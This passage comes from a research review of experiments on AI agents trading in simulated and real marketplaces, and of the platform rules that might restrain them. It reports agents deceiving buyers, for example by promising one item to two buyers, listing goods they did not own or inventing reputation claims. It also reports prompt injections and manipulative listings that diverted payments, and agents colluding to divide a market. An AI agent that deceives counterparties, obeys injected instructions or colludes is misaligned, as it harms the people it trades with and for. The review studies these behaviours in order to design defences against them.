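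Agents strongly favoured early offers. They chose the first proposal they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time and almost never chose the third, which Bansal and colleagues describe as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed. The advantage was smaller in at least one case. When hiring contractors, GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent, a ratio of 4.5. A customer loses nothing by taking the first proposal if the later ones are no better, but where agents behave like this, a restaurant gains more from answering faster than from cutting its prices.

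The evidence on how a seller's position in search results affects agents' choices is less consistent. In Magentic Marketplace, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose about equally among three identical businesses, regardless of their order. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found large position effects that differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4 chose products from the top half of the page 77 per cent of the time in that experiment, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved similarly, according to *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026). Those pages showed eight products instead of three businesses, so a model's bias on one layout may not predict its bias on another.

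*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) asked 28 models to choose between two or three New York hotels, and repeated each choice with the order swapped. Five small models took the earlier-listed option 88 to 100 per cent of the time, so whoever orders the list largely decides what they book. Kireyev classed the other 23 as responding to the hotels themselves, but this category included models that took the earlier option up to 85 per cent of the time, and one did so nearly 81 per cent of the time. The models also spent different amounts. On the same set of paired choices, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393.

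### Manipulative descriptions

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses write manipulative descriptions. The psychological tactics were fake credentials ("Michelin Guide featured"), invented popularity, and warnings of food poisoning at competitors. Other descriptions contained a prompt injection. The basic version ordered agents to choose the business, and the strong version added a fake emergency alert about the business's rivals.

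| Model | Psychological tactics | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Virtually no effect | Virtually no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect from the strong version in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | More payments to the manipulators | Often diverted every payment |
| GPT-OSS-20b, Qwen3-4B | More payments, especially after fake credentials and invented popularity | Often diverted every payment |

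A seventh model, Qwen3-14b, seldom managed to pay anyone, so its results reveal little about manipulation.

### What an operator could change

An operator cannot make a customer's model less easily misled, but it controls most of the conditions in which these weaknesses matter. The experiment directly supports returning fewer, better-matched results. Bansal and colleagues did not test three other measures an operator could take. It could match on amenities as well as menus, and move awards and hygiene ratings out of the free-text description into fields that it fills in after checking them. To reduce the advantage of speed, it could also hold all proposals until a short deadline and deliver them together.

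Developers can also reduce hasty commitment through training. In one example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), an untrained seller's agent with a list price of $34.99 settled on the buyer who opened at $10.50, because the other bids were slightly lower. This mistake is different from taking the fastest offer. After training by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, the agent quoted the list price to all three buyers and compared their responses.

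Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, used a simulated freight market to test several of an operator's options. Fifty agents, running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, chose among 20 haulage companies for 30 simulated days. Each agent ranked three companies, and the load went to the highest-ranked one with room for it. On the first day, up to 76 per cent of requests named the same company as first choice, far more than it could carry. As each agent's list grew from 10 companies to 15, business became much more concentrated with the OpenAI and Google models, but concentration stayed flat with Anthropic's Claude.

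Showing each company's remaining capacity, so that agents could see when the obvious choice was full, cut concentration by a third and doubled the shippers' gains from trade. Shuffling the list, showing which companies were popular and mixing models from different developers had no clear effect. Shuffling probably failed because the agents chose the same companies for their price and reliability, not their place in the list.

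Liu, Shang and Jin (2026), in *Diagon*, ran markets in which 25 agents hired each other for tasks such as data analysis. They found that local rule changes could have unintended effects on trading relationships, behaviour and welfare across the whole market. An operator that changes its search or payment rules therefore needs to retest the entire market.

### Promises that sellers cannot keep

Each purchase in Magentic Marketplace is independent of the others. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead simulates a second-hand market in which a seller who has sold a phone no longer has it. The study began with three base markets, each with 100 agents and lasting 30 simulated days. One market ran entirely on GPT-5.5, one on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and one on GPT-5.4-mini. Every agent bought and sold on behalf of a fictional person whose stock came from real eBay listings.

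The researchers then copied each market as it stood on day 30 and ran the copies for seven more days. In each copy, one of five models took control of the same 20 agents, while the other 80 kept the original model. The 20 agents received one of three sets of instructions:

- *Ordinary* instructions told them to trade profitably, describe goods truthfully and list only what they owned.
- *Deadline* instructions added targets of three sales within five days and two purchases within three.
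- *Adversarial* instructions told them to extract money from other traders, for example by listing goods they did not have.

Three markets, five models and three sets of instructions gave 45 continuations. Adding up the attempts of the 20 agents across all of them gives these totals:

| Failure | Example | Ordinary | Deadline | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated condition | Listing a phone in good condition as like new | 9 | 6 | 1,056 |
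| Item not owned | Listing a phone the seller never had or has already sold | 34 | 31 | 233 |
| Double promise | Promising one phone to two buyers | 71 | 107 | 116 |
| Premature confirmation | Confirming a sale before the parcel is due | 188 | 202 | 284 |
| Privacy or off-platform dealing | Sharing an address or asking for payment elsewhere | 1,011 | 884 | 2,056 |
| False reputation claim | Boasting of reviews that do not exist | 26 | 40 | 37 |

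All five models made more double promises under the deadline instructions, although those instructions included no request to break a rule. Total double promises rose by 51 per cent, while deals in which a tested agent was the seller rose by only 18 per cent, so extra trading explains only part of the increase. False reputation claims did no harm because no trader acted on one.

Wang and colleagues also counted deals that both sides confirmed as complete even though the item was missing or worse than described. These made up 15.4 per cent of the tested sellers' agreed deals under ordinary instructions and 33.4 per cent under adversarial ones. The share rose from 13.9 to 55.5 per cent for GPT-5.4, but only from 13.1 to 16.2 per cent for GPT-5.5. The overall completion rate fell only from 86 to 83 per cent, so an operator tracking that rate alone would have noticed very little.

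Average weekly earnings rose from $20 per tested agent under ordinary instructions to $33 under adversarial ones, mostly through sales of goods the sellers never had. These figures assume that buyers pay for such goods and never get their money back. In a second calculation, Wang and colleagues assumed that every buyer who inspected an item before confirming would discover a problem and refuse the sale. Average earnings were then $17.65 under ordinary instructions and $18.18 under adversarial ones, so cheating added little. The original difference is also not statistically distinguishable from zero without an accounting rule that sets aside implausibly high recorded costs.

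The agents had no reliable way to inspect items. When a buyer inspected an item, the simulator returned the quality recorded with the listing, which matched the seller's description in 16,357 of 16,396 cases. An operator that offers inspection needs to base it on the item itself, or the inspection will only repeat the seller's claims.

### What a reservation rule would remove

BazaarBench deliberately does not reserve an item when a seller accepts an offer, because people on real marketplaces often arrange sales by message and keep track of their own promises. In one case, a GPT-5.5 agent under ordinary instructions promised its only Galaxy tablet to a buyer for $27 and then offered it to a second buyer as a backup. When the second buyer accepted, the agent noted in its reasoning that a double sale would be a problem but confirmed both deals.

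A reservation rule would make the platform refuse the second acceptance. Wang and colleagues did not test such a rule, but their breakdown of the bad deals shows how many it could have affected.

| Problem with a completed deal | Ordinary | Adversarial | Would a reservation stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item had gone to another buyer | 126 | 176 | Yes, if the platform tracks the item itself |
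| The seller never had the item | 13 | 73 | No |
| The item existed, but in worse condition than stated | 2 | 121 | No |
| All | 141 | 370 | |

The rule could therefore have prevented at most 89 per cent of the bad deals under ordinary instructions and 48 per cent under adversarial ones. The actual reduction could be smaller, because a dishonest seller that cannot sell a tablet twice may start listing tablets it does not have.

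The platform must also reserve the item rather than the listing. One GPT-5.4-mini agent sold a phone charger, listed the same charger again and accepted offers from three more buyers. A rule that allowed one buyer per listing would still have let one of those three deals through.

The remaining failures need other controls. The platform could require sellers to prove they have an item before listing it, and have someone else check its condition. It could also refuse any confirmation made before inspection or delivery, since it already has the scheduled time. Privacy is harder to protect because ten of the 31 actions accept free text. But 369 of the 1,011 privacy and off-platform attempts under ordinary instructions were photos that agents sent without choosing the available privacy protection, which an operator could turn on by default.

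### Real goods and unequal agents

Unlike these simulations, Project Deal involved real goods and owners who could judge the results. Anthropic used the same market rules in all four runs, so the comparison isolates the effect of the agents' models. In the two mixed runs, participants represented by Claude Opus 4.5 completed about two more deals than those represented by Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus sold 44 items in one mixed run that Haiku sold in the other, and Opus obtained $3.64 more per item on average. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers pushed the price up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby, and a buyer negotiated the price down to $35.

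Buyers using the weaker model also paid more. Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The averages cover different goods, which may explain part of the gap. The $2.45 saving for Opus buyers is a better estimate because it compares prices for the same items.

Principals could do little to offset this disadvantage with better instructions. Sellers who asked their agents to bargain hard got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices. Buyers who did the same did not pay less. Participants also did not reliably notice which model had served them better. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

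Some mistakes would not appear in any platform's records. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. The sale was valid in every respect an operator could check, and only the owner could have stopped it. Another agent invented a story about moving house while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog.

An operator could narrow the price gap by showing both agents what similar goods recently sold for. Anthropic did not test this. Public price histories can also help sellers keep prices high.

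### When the operator profits from the bias

Better search and honest labels help buyers only if the operator wants to provide them. An operator that sells prominent positions may earn more by ranking products badly. Affonso simulated a platform with six sellers and one shopping agent, in which the platform and the sellers both learned from their profits. The platform could rank products by quality, by the sellers' payments, or by a mixture. Sellers could pay for position and make their descriptions more manipulative.

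The shopping agent was a formula with built-in biases. It scored each product as

0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bonuses,

and the first position carried a bonus of 1.30. The best product had a quality of 0.90 and a price of 0.49, which gives a score of about −0.01 without bonuses. The worst had a quality of 0.20 and a price of 0.32, for a score of about −0.07. If the worst product stands first and the best stands fourth, the bonus lifts the worst to about 1.23. Under the model's choice rule, the agent is then about 3.5 times as likely to buy it. Affonso measures the buyer's gain as quality minus price, so the purchase brings −0.12 instead of 0.41.

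Each simulation ran for 20,000 rounds, and Affonso repeated it 100 times. When only the platform learned, buyers' gains fell by 27.0 per cent compared with an honest market. When only the sellers learned and the platform ranked by quality, buyers gained 9.6 per cent, because better sellers earned more per sale and could spend more on their descriptions. When both sides learned, buyers lost 37.1 per cent, more than the 17.4 per cent expected from adding the two effects. The platform had learned to sell the positions that the agent favoured, which gave sellers a reason to pay for them.

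In a further test, Affonso fixed the ranking rule and let only the sellers adapt. Their efforts left buyers 7 to 9 per cent better off as long as payments made up no more than two-thirds of the ranking. When payments alone determined the ranking, buyers' gains fell by 69 per cent. Affonso calls the switch binary but tested nothing between these two levels, so the point at which sellers' efforts start to harm buyers is unknown.

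Affonso calls the joint effect *vertical tacit collusion*. The term fits awkwardly with the usual sense of collusion, because the platform and the sellers never coordinate, the sellers' profits fall, and the platform writes the rules that collusion would break. Since there is no coordination, a monitor that looks for secret messages or agreements would find nothing. Participants would need to be able to check the ranking rule.

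The size of the harm depends heavily on the assumed biases. When the agent judged only quality and price, the extra harm from joint learning fell from 19.7 percentage points to 0.7. Affonso set the position bonus to match the strong preference for top places reported in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*. The leading models in Magentic Marketplace did not share that preference. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* also found that a "Sponsored" tag lowered a product's chance of selection, while the platform's "Overall Pick" badge raised it considerably. Labelling paid positions may therefore offset some of their advantage, but an operator that awards its own badges can also use them to steer agents.

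### How the experiments' limits compare

| Study | What it varied | Buyers | Length | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | Search, list length, sellers' descriptions | Invented customers | One request each | Models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Ezaki and colleagues | List length, information shown | Invented companies | 30 simulated days | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models |
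| Wang and colleagues | Instructions, model | Invented people | 30 simulated days, then 7 | Five models, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 |
| Anthropic | Model | 69 employees | One week | Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 |
| Affonso | Who learns, ranking rule | A formula | 20,000 rounds | None |

BazaarBench measures how often agents make bad deals, but not what those deals would later cost a seller, because its invented buyers do not return faulty goods, complain to a bank or leave the platform. Project Deal had real owners, but they had little reason to cheat each other.

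Short experiments also miss adaptation. The businesses in Magentic Marketplace did not learn that fast replies gave them an advantage, so they never began competing on speed, as the results suggest they would. In BazaarBench, new failures were still reaching completed deals in the last ten days of every base market, so 30 days was too short to show where the numbers would settle. Wang and colleagues also ran each combination of market, model and instructions only once. Affonso's simulation leaves plenty of time for learning, but it contains no language model that could detect a bad ranking and respond to it.

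Newer models have superseded those in Magentic Marketplace and Project Deal, so the exact rates will have changed, though not necessarily for the better in every respect. GPT-5.5 largely ignored the instructions to cheat that GPT-5.4 followed, but under ordinary instructions it attempted 16 double promises, compared with 7 for GPT-5.4, in a similar number of sales.

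## Experiments on incentives: reputation, contracts and mediators

The BazaarBench seller that promised one tablet to two buyers faced no consequences. Other experiments give agents a reason to keep their promises and measure whether they respond. Repetition, reputation, contracts and mediators can all sustain cooperation in theory, but they performed very differently in practice.

### Four mechanisms in four games

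Tewolde and colleagues tested all four mechanisms with six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points and ran every combination of models three times, except in the reputation experiments, where partners changed at random each round. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in total.

Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the models played three games. In the *public goods game*, three players choose whether to pay into a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally. In the *traveller's dilemma*, two sellers pick a price between $2 and $5, and the one with the lower price earns more. In the *trust game*, an investor decides whether to hand over more money while a partner decides whether to share the returns.

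Under repetition and reputation, agents saw the last three rounds and faced an 80 per cent chance of another round. Under mediation and contracts, each agent drafted a mediator or a contract, the agents voted on the drafts, and the winning draft applied to everyone. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 100 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

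| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 |
| Reputation, with past partners' records too | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 |
| Mediator | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 |
| Contract | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 |

Contracts probably did best because a good one makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other agents do, so an agent doesn't have to predict their behaviour. A group also needs only one agent that can draft a good contract. In most settings, at least one draft won every agent's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time, and agents then accepted the winning contract even more often.

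Mediators did nearly as well with the stronger models. Claude and both versions of Gemini achieved about 86 per cent of the possible gain, but GPT-4o achieved only 24 per cent because it often failed to delegate. In some cases the model identified delegating as the best move but then chose at random in order to "stay unpredictable".

A contract can raise the total payoff while leaving one party worse off. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts. Claude's result varied greatly between runs, but operators that offer contracts between agents have reason to check who pays whom as well as the total.

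The ranking also depends on the game. A further test used the stag hunt, in which cooperation is already an equilibrium and the players only have to trust each other to choose it. Reputation came first in this game, where its simpler version averaged 4.96 points out of 5, and contracts came last among the mechanisms with 4.33. GPT-4o and Qwen did badly under contracts, perhaps because the extra steps confused them.

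### Why changing partners hurt, and more information did not help

Replacing a fixed partner with a new one each round cut the average from 59 to 32. Part of the drop came from early defections. Before any history existed, every model except the two Geminis defected 50 to 100 per cent of the time in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. Those defections became part of the agents' records, and agents defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round.

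Models cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no history. In an analysis of their written reasoning, uncertainty about the other players appeared in 58 per cent of cases under reputation. Reciprocity, the idea of answering good conduct with good conduct, did not appear, although reputation systems rely on it. Tewolde and colleagues contrast these results with an earlier experiment in which people tended to give more when reciprocity was indirect, so the success of ratings among human traders may not carry over to agents.

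The models did even worse when the record included past partners' histories, although theory favours the fuller record. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models handle long histories badly, and a shorter record improved cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. But so did a lower chance of another round, which should weaken the incentive to cooperate. Changing either setting made little difference under repetition. The models may have been following a general tendency to cooperate with a familiar partner, without calculating the value of future rounds.

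A platform could do some of this interpretation for its agents by showing them a label, such as "broke a promise to a trader in good standing", instead of a list of past moves. Its software would work out the label from the record. Tewolde and colleagues leave reputation systems with built-in norms of this kind to future work.

### What happens when owners switch to better earners

Principals may drop agents that earn little. To simulate this, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and, over 1,000 steps, increased the share of those that earned more. Without a mechanism, the average gain fell from 7 per cent to 2 per cent, because cooperative models lost out to those that exploited them. With repetition, it rose from 59 per cent to 99 per cent, and it rose to 100 per cent with mediators and with contracts. The method does not apply to reputation, because results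 under reputation do not break down into separate pairings.

The direction of these results matters more than the exact figures. Competition between models helps the operator when a rule makes cooperation advantageous, and makes matters worse when no such rule exists. However, the calculation only covers selection among six fixed models. Owners on a real platform could also rewrite their agents' instructions to exploit the rule.

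### A barter market with saboteurs

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, tested similar mechanisms in a busier setting, a barter market of eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent produced one of three goods, losing 1 point for each unit it made and gaining 3 points for each unit it consumed of the other two. To get those goods, it had to barter with a fixed set of seven to nine neighbours. An agent offered a trade could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. Goods spoiled at 20 per cent a round, which penalised hoarding.

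Each market ran for 200 rounds. Four saboteurs programmed to always cheat joined after round 50, four more after round 100 and another eight after round 150. From then on, they made up 16 of the 34 agents. The table shows the average total points earned per honest agent.

| Added mechanism | How it works | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Completes the trade if both sides delegate | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
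| Choice of partners | Agents cut links and request new ones | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Automatic regulator | Warns, then fines, then suspends | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| None | Agents only talk and remember | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | A party that breaks one pays 6 points | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Reputation score | Everyone sees a running average | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints court | Victims pay 1 point to file | 206 | 189 | 852 |
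| Paid punishment | Spend 1 point to cost another agent 3 | 189 | 160 | 685 |

The mediator guaranteed delivery on both sides, charged no fee and took one action to use. Agents sent 58 per cent of trades through it and traded directly in the rest, where none of them cheated. Ng and Shen think this was because an agent that doubted its partner could insist on mediation.

The paper attributes the poor results of paid punishment to agents leaving the expense to others, and those of the court to its filing fee and the 2-point fine for a false complaint. These explanations are incomplete. If agents had ignored both institutions, they would have earned about as much as agents in the market with no added mechanism. Instead they earned 35 to 41 per cent less in the first 50 rounds, before any saboteur arrived. They may have spent points punishing and suing each other, or the institutions may have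 discouraged them from trading. Chance may also have played a large part, as each market ran only once.

The market without a mechanism was also a stronger baseline than its name suggests because it effectively included repetition. Its agents met the same neighbours for 200 rounds and remembered how each had behaved. The reputation score added little to that memory because it changed slowly. Each trade counted for a tenth of the new score, so an agent that started at 1.0 and cheated six times in a row still had a score of 0.53.

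Contracts ranked first in Tewolde and colleagues' games, but Ng and Shen's barter market completed 2,717 trades with contracts and 12,563 without them. In the games, players voted before play on one contract for everybody. In the market, two agents had to propose, review, sign and carry out a separate contract for each deal. Of 4,817 contracts, agents rejected 723 and let 725 expire, and they broke 21 per cent of the 3,330 that fell due. An operator could avoid much of this by writing one standard contract that applies unless both sides opt out, though Ng and Shen did not test that.

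In a second phase, the researchers replaced the programmed saboteurs with language models and rewrote the attack instructions six times to try to break the mediated market. The most damaging version cited real trades and added claims about motives that no one could check, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. It also flooded agents with bait offers. Honest agents' earnings fell by 13 per cent, largely because they traded less with each other. The mediator protected the trades that took place but could not make agents want to trade. Each version was run only once, and the first had raised earnings by 14 per cent, so the 13 per cent fall may be partly due to chance.

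### Who pays to enforce a rule

Punishing a cheat benefits everyone but uses up only the punisher's resources. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied whether models would do it anyway. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each had 20 tokens a round, and the group's contributions grew by 60 per cent before being shared equally. When all seven were in one group, an agent got back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of each token it contributed.

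At the start of each round, every agent chose between two groups. Members of one group received 20 extra tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding and punishing each other. Members of the other group could not reward or punish each other.

| Model | Rounds in the group with sanctions | Average contribution (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 14.3 |
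| GPT-4o | 98% | 13.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59% | 14.9 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 11.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 70% | 12.6 |
| o1-preview | 48% | 9.2 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 43% | 9.3 |
| o1-mini | 28% | 5.4 |

The reasoning models, in the lower five rows, contributed less, and several often avoided the group with sanctions. At medium effort, o3-mini always joined that group but gave only about half its tokens. The rows for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run.

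The models that did enforce the rules mostly used rewards. People in the original human experiment gave 1.66 punishments for every reward, while no model exceeded 0.88. An operator that expects its users' agents to punish cheats may therefore find that they reward honest traders instead.

All these models are now old, and whether a model reasons no longer predicts whether it will cooperate. In Tewolde and colleagues' games, newer models defected without a mechanism whether or not they reasoned first. The instructions also differed, because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents no goal. Both results favour enforcement that the platform itself carries out and pays for.

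### Deposits behind sellers' claims

Deposits are one such form of enforcement. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a market with ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. A good product cost the seller $4 to make and sold for $8, while a poor one cost $2 and sold for $3. A seller made $6 by passing off a poor product as good, compared with $4 by selling a good one. Buyers learned the true quality only after paying and could then leave a good or bad rating.

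In every round, the researchers asked sellers how they would respond to five known weaknesses of reputation systems. The figures show how often sellers chose the dishonest or manipulative option.

- *Leaving the market*: 100 per cent would sell poor goods in a final round.
- *Starting again*: 63 per cent would take a new identity to clear bad reviews.
- *Being new*: 43 per cent would sell poor goods before buyers knew them.
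- *Building up trust*: 23 per cent would cut prices to gain a high rating quickly, perhaps to exploit it later.
- *Delayed ratings*: 16 per cent would cheat before the reviews appeared.

Lei and colleagues overstate their evidence when they conclude that agents exploit these weaknesses without instruction, because each question described the weakness and offered the exploit as one of two answers. Sellers answering the question about new identities also read that they had committed fraud and collected many bad reviews. Sellers' behaviour in the market is better evidence. They reset their identities about 11 times per ten-round run, and 26 per cent of the products they listed were poor ones advertised as good. In a separate set of runs, such products made up 13 per cent of sales.

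Bad ratings did not reduce sales in this market, because buyers had enough money to buy everything on offer and did. A seller that cared only about profit would have cheated every time. The experiment therefore shows how GPT-4o behaves when ratings don't affect its sales, and provides little evidence about markets where a poor rating loses customers.

In a second version, sellers could back a claim of good quality with an $8 deposit. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1 and collect the deposit if the claim was false. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability *p*, a cheating seller earns 6 − 8*p* dollars on average, which is less than the $4 an honest seller earns once *p* exceeds one quarter. Lei and colleagues then posted alarming messages to the sellers about higher platform fees, a price war or an urgent debt.

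| Message to sellers | False sales with ratings only | False sales with deposits available |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 of 357 | 14.0 of 462 |
| Higher fees | 7.4 of 481 | 0 of 446 |
| Price war | 9.8 of 479 | 8.0 of 526 |
| Urgent debt | 9.6 of 444 | 1.0 of 454 |

Sellers' profits and buyers' gains were higher with deposits in all four cases. Without any message, buyers' total gain nearly doubled, from $776 to $1,485. Deposits made little difference to cheating during the price war, which Lei and colleagues attribute to squeezed profit margins. However, the platform fixed all prices and the messages changed no cost or payment, so margins stayed the same. The test therefore measured how sellers react to worrying news, not to real financial pressure. Cheating was far rarer in the runs with messages, but sellers could talk to each other only in those runs, so the two sets are hard to compare.

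With deposits available and no message, sellers' reported total profit equals exactly $4 for each good product, $1 for each poor one sold honestly and $6 for each false sale, with no deduction for forfeited deposits. Unless the accounts leave out forfeits, the sellers who still cheated either offered no deposit or met buyers who did not challenge them. An operator could address the first case by requiring a deposit for every claim of good quality, and the second by checking a sample of sales itself.

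### Shared resources: quotas, prices and deposits

Agents can also harm each other without breaking a promise, by overusing something they share. The 2024 experiment GovSim gave groups of agents a common resource that would run out if they took too much. Hyland-Wood and colleagues report that 43 of its 45 combinations of model and scenario ended in collapse. Those models have since been superseded, but Tewolde and colleagues tested newer ones on a related problem, a public goods game in which players add to a pool instead of drawing from it. When told to maximise their own points, the newer models achieved only 3 per cent of the possible gain without contracts but 88 per cent with them, which suggests that a suitable rule can largely solve the problem.

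One way for a platform to ration a shared resource is a *quota*. Suppose 50 agents use a search service that can answer 1,000 queries a minute. A quota of 20 queries a minute per agent guarantees that the service never overloads, but it wastes capacity when demand is uneven. If one agent needs 60 queries and the others need 10 each, the quota refuses 40 queries even though total demand is only 550. The quota must also apply to each principal rather than each agent, or an owner can double its share by registering a second agent.

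A *price* adapts better to different needs. If each extra query costs other users a total of 2 cents in delays, a 2-cent charge leaves only the queries worth at least that much to the agent's principal. However, the operator has to estimate the cost of the delay, and the charge will not restrain an agent whose owner gave it no budget or never reads the bill. In PriceBench, models spent widely different amounts on the same hotels, which suggests that some will pay far more readily than others.

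A *deposit* suits cases where the platform can tell only afterwards whether the use was wasteful. The luxury shop whose handbags Meta's agent reserved for hours could take $20 per reservation, return it if the customer buys or releases the bag in time, and keep it otherwise. Honest shoppers would get their deposit back unless they changed their minds too late.

Limiting one harmful act can also lead agents to switch to another. In one condition of their simulated town, Hyland-Wood and colleagues allowed a fixed number of each kind of harmful act, and software blocked any beyond that. No run exceeded its limits, but in one run agents used up their allowance for intimidation and turned to punching. A shop that limits reservations should watch for agents that instead buy everything and return it.

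### When nobody agrees on the payoffs

The proofs for the four mechanisms assume that agents find the right strategy, expect the others to find it too, and lose nothing by taking extra steps. Mediators came closest to meeting these conditions in both the games and the barter market, because delegating takes one action and requires little trust in the other agents. Reputation did poorly in both. It requires agents to interpret a stranger's past behavior and to believe that future strangers will interpret theirs.

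These experiments also gave every agent its payoffs as numbers. A person selling a late parent's camera may not know what it is worth to them, and may disagree with the buyer about whether a scratch counts as damage. Some mechanisms need this information more than others. A mediator needs to know only the agreed terms, not how much either side values the goods. The amount set by a contract or deposit must exceed the gain from cheating, so someone has to estimate that gain. Tewolde and colleagues add that money cannot always make up for a loss, for example when a person is attached to an item.

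Deposits deter cheating even less when the facts are disputed. In Lei and colleagues' market, every product was plainly good or poor, and a challenge always revealed which. If honest sellers wrongly lost one deposit in ten, they would earn $3.20 per sale on average instead of $4, and buyers would have to catch more than 35 per cent of false claims, up from 25 per cent, to make cheating unprofitable. The error rate could be much higher for goods whose quality is a matter of taste.

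A mechanism's failure in a simple game is therefore more informative than its success. Agents that misread a three-round record with stated payoffs are unlikely to do better with months of vague reviews. A contract that works when everyone knows the stakes may still fail when they don't. An operator can learn more from a trial with its own goods, message formats and users' agents. The contracts in the barter market failed partly because agents declined to sign them, so the operator should record how often agents use the mechanism as well as how often they cheat.

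## Experiments on rule enforcement: prompts, penalties, prevention and dishonest operators

Two sellers that quietly stay out of each other's markets make no claim that anyone could challenge, whereas a buyer can expose a false claim about a product. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether rules can restrain agents that divide markets this way, comparing a written ban in the agents' instructions with fines imposed from outside.

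### Two firms that divide a market

The simulated market had two products and two firms, each run by an agent. Each round, the agents decided how much of each product to make, and a product's price fell as the firms' total output of it rose. Economists call this Cournot competition. The agents saw past quantities, prices and profits but could not message each other.

This experiment set out to replicate an earlier one by Lin and others, whose figures show why collusion is tempting. If the firms together make *Q* units of a product, each unit sells for 100 − *Q*/2 dollars. Firm 1 can make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and Firm 2's costs are the reverse.

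| | Each firm's output per round | Price of each product | Each firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 46.7 of its cheaper product, 26.7 of the other | $63.33 | $1,444 |
| Market division | 60 of its cheaper product, none of the other | $70 | $1,800 |
| Equal restriction | 30 of each product | $70 | $1,500 |

Under competition, neither firm could earn more by changing only its own output. Market division raises both firms' profits, while buyers pay more and get fewer units. Either firm could earn an extra $200 in a single round by making 20 units of the other's product, so the division lasts only if each firm expects the other to retaliate.

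The researchers scored each run from tier 0 (no evidence of collusion) to tier 4 (severe). The score depended on how much each firm specialised and how much one firm dominated each product, compared with a competitive market. The market division in the table would score 4.

### A written ban and a schedule of fines

Each set of rules had 90 runs, split evenly among GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the three possible pairings of these models. Without rules, the agents were told to maximise long-run profit. The written ban added a notice that prohibited collusion, market division and artificial limits on output, and warned the agents that someone might be monitoring their decisions.

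The fines followed a *governance graph*, a public file that listed every standing a firm could have and every permitted move between them. A firm in good standing could receive a warning, then a fine, then a suspension. It could return to good standing by competing again or, after a warning or suspension, by waiting for the sanction to expire.

Two ordinary programs applied the graph. The *Oracle* searched the public quantities for evidence, such as firms changing output together or specialising in different products, and opened a case when a measure crossed a fixed threshold. The *Controller* imposed only the sanctions the file allowed and logged each one. A fine took 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. Before every decision, each agent received a notice giving both firms' standing and what that agent had to do to recover.

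| | No rules | Written ban | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean tier, GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Mean tier, Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |

The written ban had no reliable effect. Grok-4 Fast colluded less under it, but GPT-5 Mini colluded more. Fines lowered average collusion in all six combinations of models, though the agents kept testing the limits. The Controller issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and acted in 81 of the 90 runs.

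Besides announcing penalties, the notices advised firms to diversify across products and reported their progress towards recovery. The study did not include runs with the notices but no fines, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from the advice.

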